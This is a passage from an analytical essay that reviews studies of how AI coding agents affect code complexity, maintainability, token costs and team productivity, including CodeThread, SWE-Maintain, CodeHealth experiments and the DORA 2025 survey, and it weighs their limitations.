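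He et al. suspect that developers were enthusiastic about Cursor at first, became frustrated when it did poorly on harder work, and used it less. They found that the gain persisted in months when someone was still editing the instructions file. This fits their explanation, but people are also more likely to edit that file when they are busy with the project. The study has no data on how much anyone used Cursor or which AI models they chose. Volunteers can also drop a tool more easily than employees whose company has told them to use it.

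*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. The study dated each project's adoption from its first pull request by an agent, in most cases between April and July 2025. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

The gain in speed depended on whether a project had used AI before. In the 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor, commits rose by 36% on average and lines added by 77%. The gain in lines was at least 49% in each of the following six months. The 117 projects that had already used such an editor got the extra complexity, but their commits rose by only 3% and by the sixth month were about 35% lower than expected.

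This second group is small, and Agarwal and colleagues could match it with only 73 other projects. Its projects were also more popular and received more pull requests, so review may have been holding them back. Their complexity had already risen two months before they adopted agents, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. The result for the 401 projects is more reliable, and shows that a gain can outlast the initial enthusiasm. But six months is far too short to show whether upkeep will eventually reduce that gain.

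### How agents cope with code that agents wrote

Warnings and complexity scores are only indirect signs of how hard code is to change. A researcher can measure this directly by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from code that people wrote and once from code that an agent wrote.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, created a test of this kind, called CodeThread, from 1,377 tasks in existing benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of certain functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the original code had passed and didn't already complete the next task, such as fixing a bug. An agent then did that next task, starting either from the agent's version or from the human original.

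The tests covered four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four benchmarks. Agents completed fewer tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Some of the other figures come from very few tasks, such as GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark, which was two tasks out of 16. The overall pattern is more reliable, because it draws on 454 cases in which an agent succeeded from one version of the code and failed from the other. In 64% of those cases, the agent succeeded from the human-written version.

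The clearest warning sign in the agent's code was a change in how it handled errors or bad input. For example, where the original function stopped with an error message, the agent's version might return an empty value and let the program continue. The existing tests didn't check for this, but the rest of the program could depend on the original behavior. Patel and colleagues had another AI model look for the cause of the failures in such cases, and it traced only about a fifth of them to the changed handling. Complexity and length did not explain the failures, and most of the gap between agent-written and human code remains unexplained.

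Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents over several tasks. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

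Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew to 14 points when agents also had to keep everything from the earlier tasks working, with success rates of 33.6% from the developers' code and 19.6% from their own.

Most of the gap came from mistakes that agents had already made. In 68% of cases, the agent's code was failing tests of an earlier task before the next task began. In one sequence, an agent added a function that reads a list of code changes from a piece of text. It split the text into lines and lost the characters that end each line, so the function failed tests that the agent couldn't see. The next task needed something similar, and the agent copied its faulty method and failed again. The same agent succeeded when it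 started from the developers' version of the code.

When the earlier tests did pass, the gap disappeared. After leaving out tasks that an agent's earlier change had already solved, Pan and colleagues found that agents succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. The 2.7-point difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval (−0.5 to +6.1) includes zero.

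The two results seem to contradict each other. In CodeThread, agents did worse on agent-written code even though all of it had passed the existing tests, while Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage once the tests passed.

The results may differ partly because "passing the tests" means something different in each study. CodeThread's tests let through changes in how functions handle bad input. Pan and colleagues used tests aimed at each change and checked that every test failed before the developers made the change and passed afterward. These tests probably caught more of the agents' mistakes, so the programs that passed had fewer. In both studies, though, the problems came from code that didn't behave as the rest of the program or its users needed. Neither study found that complicated code made the next task fail more often.

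CodeThread was also a harsher test, because agents had to rewrite the functions that the next task depended on, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier ones. The tasks in cases where earlier tests passed were also easier. Agents working from the developers' code completed more than half of those tasks, but less than a quarter of the rest. An awkward starting point may matter less when the task is easy.

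The results are also closer than they look. The 2.7-point advantage counts an attempt as successful only if the earlier work also still works. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. CodeThread's average drop on bug fixes was about four points, just outside that range. So agent-written code that passes good tests is probably only slightly harder for the next agent to work on, if at all, but code that has already broken something is much harder.

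A team can check for broken behavior more easily than it can judge whether code is elegant. Pan and colleagues hid the earlier tests from the agents, but a team that runs its old tests after every change would notice most of these failures immediately. The 68% figure therefore overstates the problem for a careful team, though it may be realistic for one with few tests.

Even good tests can miss problems that appear in later tasks. In another of Pan and colleagues' sequences, an agent had to make an old scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined some missing names for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the tests used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. In the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because other code needed the missing names.

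### How people cope with it

An agent may have no trouble reading tangled code that a person finds difficult. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Then 75 others, working without AI, each received one of the finished programs at random and developed it further.

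The people who received AI-assisted code took about as long as those who received code written without AI, and they felt similarly productive. The quality of their work was also similar, as measured by an automatic score and by how much of the code their tests covered. In the first stage, the median time for people who used AI was 30.7% shorter than for those who didn't. That comparison is weaker because the researchers let people who preferred AI use it, rather than assigning people at random.

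This result supports the optimists, but the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. If AI-assisted code had been moderately harder to change, the experiment would have had a more than 40% chance of missing the effect. Nearly half of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers relied on many people's own estimates of how long they had worked. The task involved adding only one feature, whereas technical debt usually builds up over many. The developers used the assistants of late 2024, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and decided for themselves what to keep, so the result is weak evidence about how easily people could change a program that an agent wrote over several months with nobody reading the code.

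In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by Copilot, Claude, Devin or Cursor with 508 files that people had created in the same 100 projects at around the same time. They followed what happened to every file for at least six months, up to January 2026.

The agent-written files received 1,543 commits, compared with 1,695 for the human-written files. The difference was largest in the first month, when the agents' files received about half as many. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to the agents' files, compared with 17% for the human files, and new features made up 22%, compared with 15%. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, so in these projects people did most of the maintenance on code that agents had created.

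Sawada and colleagues warn that a file can also go unchanged because nobody understands or uses it. Their result also seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that programmers returned to AI-written code more often than to human code after the first week. But Mao and colleagues mostly studied chatbot-written fragments that people had put into their own files, while Sawada and colleagues studied whole files from agents. A new file that does one separate job may need less attention than a function in the middle of a busy program.

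### Whether better agents could pay off the debt

Most of this evidence concerns older AI tools, and several of the studies can't say which models they measured.

| Study | AI tested | Period or models |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants chosen by the participants | October 2024 to January 2025 |
| He and colleagues | Cursor | Adopted by March 2025, followed to August 2025, models unknown |
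| Agarwal and colleagues | Ten agents, including Codex and Claude Code | Followed to November 2025, models unknown |
| Sawada and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor | Files created by July 2025, models unknown |
| Patel and colleagues | One agent system with four models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Five coding systems with two models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

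None of the researchers report testing Claude Opus 4.5 or the Fable models, which Willison credits with the biggest improvements. Better models might write code that needs less upkeep. They could also maintain existing code, whoever wrote it. In the mathematical model, this lowers m for every feature at once, which raises the ceiling. A team whose code doubles every year can keep the same share of its time for new work if the effort to maintain each feature halves every year.

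The strongest argument for not worrying about technical debt is that cleaning it up later will take less work, which extends Shapiro's point that cleaning up a messy program is getting cheaper. Suppose cleaning up part of a program takes ten days now and will take two days in a year. If the team loses half a day a month to the mess, waiting takes eight days in total, including the cleanup, so the team should wait. If it loses a full day a month, waiting takes 14 days, and the team should clean up now. A team that waits is betting that cleanup will get faster as expected. The calculation also counts only the team's time, and users could suffer from the mess for the year that the team waits, even if cleanup does get faster.

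There are signs that agents can do this work. Duke reports that they have reduced the routine work at his company, and the Bun project shows that they can rewrite a whole program, which used to be an expensive last resort for Shore's clients. But Bun's backlog grew afterward. In Pan and colleagues' tests, agents that inherited code failing earlier tests finished with all the tests passing only 1.9% of the time. Nobody had told the agents about the failures, so this is a poor measure of their ability to repair code, but it does suggest that a team has to ask for repairs because agents won't reliably notice the need themselves.

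A team that uses agents for upkeep also comes to depend on them. In Shore's model, a team that stops using AI loses the extra speed immediately but keeps the extra code. In one example, an agent doubles both a team's output and the upkeep each unit of code needs, and the team gives up the agent after two years. At the end of its tenth year, the team is about five percentage points less productive than if it had never used AI.

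Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* models the cost of a day's worth of new work. In the model, that cost falls from $1,678 to $1,059 when a team adopts AI, but nine months later it is back to the level without AI. By the tenth year it is $11,992, about twice the $6,183 it would have been without AI. Shore also says one manager's heaviest users of AI each spent $21,000 a month on tokens. He acknowledges that tokens could become cheaper, and recommends that companies calculate both an optimistic and a pessimistic case.

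Anthropic has used agents heavily for about a year, and METR's estimate of how fast the company improves its models shows no sign of a slowdown. But the estimate doesn't measure the condition of the company's code. Anthropic also has access to better models than its customers do, and can spend more on using them.

It is too early to see the slow effect that worries Shore. If m is 0.02 and upkeep per feature doesn't change, a team that doubled its writing speed in November 2025, when agents became dependable, would keep its monthly advantage until about October 2028.

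## How existing code quality changes what AI adds

In the upkeep model, every team starts with an empty program. Most teams that adopt AI already have years of old code, some of it clean and some so tangled that only one person understands it. They also differ in how they test, review and release their work. If AI helps much more where code and practices are good than where they are bad, the average effects on speed and complexity may fit few real teams. The relevant quality is that of a single codebase or organization, which can be excellent in an industry that is poor overall.

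### Tidying clean and messy files

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether AI breaks messy code more often than clean code. They measured messiness with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that a program calculates for each file. The score falls as the program finds more, or more severe, patterns that make code hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested conditions, duplicated passages and functions with too many branches. A file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy.

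The researchers took 5,000 short Python programs that people had written for programming contests, half of them healthy and half not. They asked AI models to rewrite each program "for maintainability and clean code" in a single attempt, then ran the tests that the contests had supplied for it. If any test failed, the AI had broken the program.

Five mid-sized models rewrote all 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running on the same model, rewrote only 1,000 because they cost more to run.

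| AI system | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Reduction in risk for healthy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |

Healthy files were about 15 to 30% less likely to break with the five mid-sized models. The difference was not statistically significant for the two Anthropic systems, but this doesn't show that they handle messy code as well as healthy code. Their relative reductions, 17% and 27%, were similar to the others, but they broke so few files that a sample of 1,000 couldn't separate a real difference from chance. The absolute gap did shrink, from between 9 and 15 percentage points for the mid-sized models to about 3 for Sonnet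 and 1 for Claude Code.

The choice of AI mattered more than the state of the code. Sonnet broke fewer unhealthy files than any mid-sized model broke healthy ones. Claude Code broke very few files, partly because its changes were cautious. Most of its successful rewrites left the CodeHealth score unchanged, and it often just renamed variables and adjusted the layout.

Borg and colleagues recommend that companies either start using AI on healthy code or clean up an area before using AI there on a large scale. This is a sensible rule for a whole codebase, but the CodeHealth score is a poor guide to whether AI will fail on a particular file. The researchers used the score, the file's length and the model's uncertainty about the text to predict which rewrites would fail. Given one rewrite that failed and one that succeeded, their method would identify the failure about 55% of the time, compared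 with 50% for a coin flip.

The files were also unlike most commercial software. Each had 60 to 120 lines and solved one self-contained puzzle, and few scored below 7. Company code can run to thousands of lines per file and depend on many other files, so messy code could cause more problems there.

Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the software that calculates CodeHealth. The other two authors are at Lund University in Sweden, where Borg also has a post. CodeScene benefits if customers decide they must measure and clean their code before using AI. The paper does include results that weaken the case for doing so, such as those for Claude Code.

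### What messy code costs a reviewing agent

An agent may cope with messy code but use more tokens, which makes the work more expensive. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens agents used to review and fix 465 pull requests, which coding agents had written for 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each pull request, one each for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers ran the whole process with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5).

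For pull requests of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7. Compounded over that 6.9-point difference, the reduction is about 22% to 35%. The agents made about as many comments on messy code as on clean code, but they took more steps to reach them.

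File size seems to explain most of this. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues controlled for file size, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared for all three models. They think poor design raises the cost by producing enormous files, which agents have to search. That is plausible, but some files are long for harmless reasons, such as holding a table of data, and the study provides no way to separate these from poorly designed files. A team that wants cheaper reviews should probably start by splitting up its largest files.

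The saving in money may also be smaller than the saving in tokens. Agents reread much of the same text at every step, and AI companies charge only a fraction of the usual price for text they have just processed. When the researchers left out the repeated text, a CodeHealth score one point higher was associated with only 2.5% to 3.7% fewer tokens in the review stage.

Only one of the four authors, Borg, works for CodeScene. The team publicly registered its hypothesis and method before it had a complete result for any pull request, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward. But the team points out that every study it cites to support CodeHealth has at least one author from the company. One of those studies is the experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with or without AI.

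There is little evidence from outside the company. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite Ramirez and Ekler, who compared a different maintainability score with an AI's success at resolving reported problems in existing projects. With the same model, the correlation was 0.10 with one set of surrounding tools and 0.44 with another. So messy code may hinder some agents much more than others.

### Whether AI amplifies an organization's habits

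DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) examines working practices, using a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025, 90% of whom used AI at work. Its main conclusion is that AI is an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

To reach this conclusion, DORA asked about 15 practices and looked for those that strengthened the link between using AI and getting good results. It found seven:

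- a clear policy on AI
- good internal data
- AI tools that can use that data
- frequent saving and undoing of changes
- small changes
- attention to users
- shared internal tools of good quality

People who used AI more said they were more effective, and the difference was largest among those who saved their changes most often.

The survey supports the part about strengths better than the part about dysfunctions. Where a practice was weak, DORA mostly found no clear benefit from AI, rather than harm. The exception was teams that paid little attention to users, where heavier use of AI went with worse team performance. Not every good practice increased every benefit, either. Among people whose teams made small changes, AI use went with better products but smaller gains in personal effectiveness. DORA suggests that people feel most effective when AI produces a lot of code at once.

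None of this shows that the practices caused the better results. Unusually skilled engineers will probably save their work carefully, and they will also get more out of AI because they notice its mistakes. A survey would then find that AI helps more where people save their work carefully, even if another company would gain nothing by copying the habit. DORA tries to compare people in similar circumstances, but it can adjust only for differences it asked about.

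DORA's measure of AI use is another problem because it combined how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem, and how much they trusted its output. Someone who gets bad code from AI will trust it less and so count as a lighter user. Some of the link between using AI and getting good results therefore comes from how DORA defined AI use. Respondents also rated their own teams, products and companies, and a happy employee may rate all of them highly.

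In a footnote, DORA says its results are comparisons between people and it has stopped calling them effects. Elsewhere the report calls the seven practices "proven to amplify" the benefits of AI, a much stronger claim than a single survey can support. DORA belongs to Google Cloud, which sells both AI tools and the kind of shared platform the report recommends.

### Written instructions for agents

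A coding agent starts each session without any information about a project's customs, so some teams keep a file of instructions alongside the code. The file might list checks to run before finishing, or explain how the team changes its database. Keeping one is a good habit that takes little effort to adopt, and it supplies some of the unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked in METR's first trial.

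In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether such files go with a smaller loss of quality. They took the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues had followed before and after each project's first pull request by an agent, and sorted them by whether they had stored any instructions or settings for AI. The table covers the projects that had shown no sign of an AI code editor before they adopted agents.

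| Change after adopting agents | No instructions | Some instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instruction files added more code than projects without them, but their complexity rose only half as much. If the files caused this, writing a few pages of instructions would be well worth a team's time.

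The difference is much less certain than it looks. If we treat the two groups as independent, the gap in complexity is about 1.3 times its standard error. A gap at least that large would appear by chance almost one time in five even if instructions made no difference. The evidence for a gap in warnings is even weaker.

It is hard to tell how much the instructions affected quality, because only 3.8% of the projects in the table with instructions had stored any before they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams may have written instructions because quality was already falling, in which case the study understates the benefit. The study could also overstate it, if teams whose agents were doing well invested more in instructions.

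The projects with instructions were also more popular and busier, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87 for the others. The researchers acknowledge that these projects may also have had more careful maintainers or better AI models. The study checked only whether an instruction file existed, so a neglected placeholder counted as much as a detailed guide. In a separate sample of company projects, developers had never changed 74% of such files after first saving them.

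This evidence makes it reasonable for a team to try writing instructions, which takes little effort. The file probably won't solve the problem, since even projects with instructions became 27% more complex.

### Why messy code may gain the most

A clean, well-documented program leaves AI less to improve, and the contest experiment offers some evidence for this. Sonnet 4.5 raised the CodeHealth score without breaking any tests in 69% of the unhealthy files, compared with 50% of the healthy ones. It improved 4.3 files for every one it broke among the unhealthy files, and 3.8 among the healthy ones. All seven systems improved unhealthy files more often, partly because a low score has more room to rise.

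AI can be less reliable on messy code and still save more time there. Suppose a change takes ten hours in a clean program and 30 hours in a messy one. If AI saves 40% of the time in the clean program and only 20% in the messy one, it saves four hours in the first and six in the second, even though the programmer with the clean code will be more impressed.

Agents may not clean up code unless asked. In the study of 465 pull requests, the fixing agent was told only to address the reviewers' comments. CodeHealth stayed the same in nearly half the cases, and where it changed, it fell more often than it rose.

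Cleaning up also requires a way to notice mistakes. The contest files all had tests, which exposed every broken program. Many neglected programs have few or no tests, so a similar failure could reach users. An agent can write the missing tests by recording what the program does now. Those tests will treat existing faults as correct, but they will reveal unintended changes.

AI has the most to offer where the code is terrible but its results are right, as in the payroll program that pays 300 people correctly with its tax rules copied into forty places. An agent could move the rules into one place, then run the old and new versions on ten years of records and compare all 36,000 payslips. The rewrite of Bun had the same advantage. If the payslips were often wrong too, a difference between the versions could be a mistake or a fix, and someone who knows the tax rules would have to decide which.

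Messy programs may also lack documentation, and an agent can explain what their code does. Such explanations probably help newcomers more than the people who wrote the code, as METR's first trial suggests.

### Opposite experiences of the same tools

In the foreword to the DORA report, Gene Kim describes a trial of AI tools at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could change and test their software independently became 20 to 30% more productive, measured by commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business system, and who had to wait longer to see whether a change worked, gained little or nothing. The figures are Adidas's own, Kim takes them from a book he co-wrote in favor of AI coding, and counting commits can overstate the gains. Still, developers on both kinds of team could have described their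 experience accurately and reached opposite conclusions about AI.

Code quality alone probably doesn't explain the most extreme disagreements. In the contest experiment, it changed the risk of breaking a file by at most 15 percentage points, while the choice of AI changed that risk by about 50 points.

People's opinions of the software industry and of AI may both come from the codebase they work on, whereas Bjarnason claims that the first opinion shapes the second. A programmer who has spent ten years on a tangled billing system has good reason to think badly of the industry, and may also see AI fail more often than someone with a clean new project does. Researchers could test this explanation by following programmers who move from a messy project to a clean one and keep the same tools. If Bjarnason is right, their opinion of AI should change little after the move.
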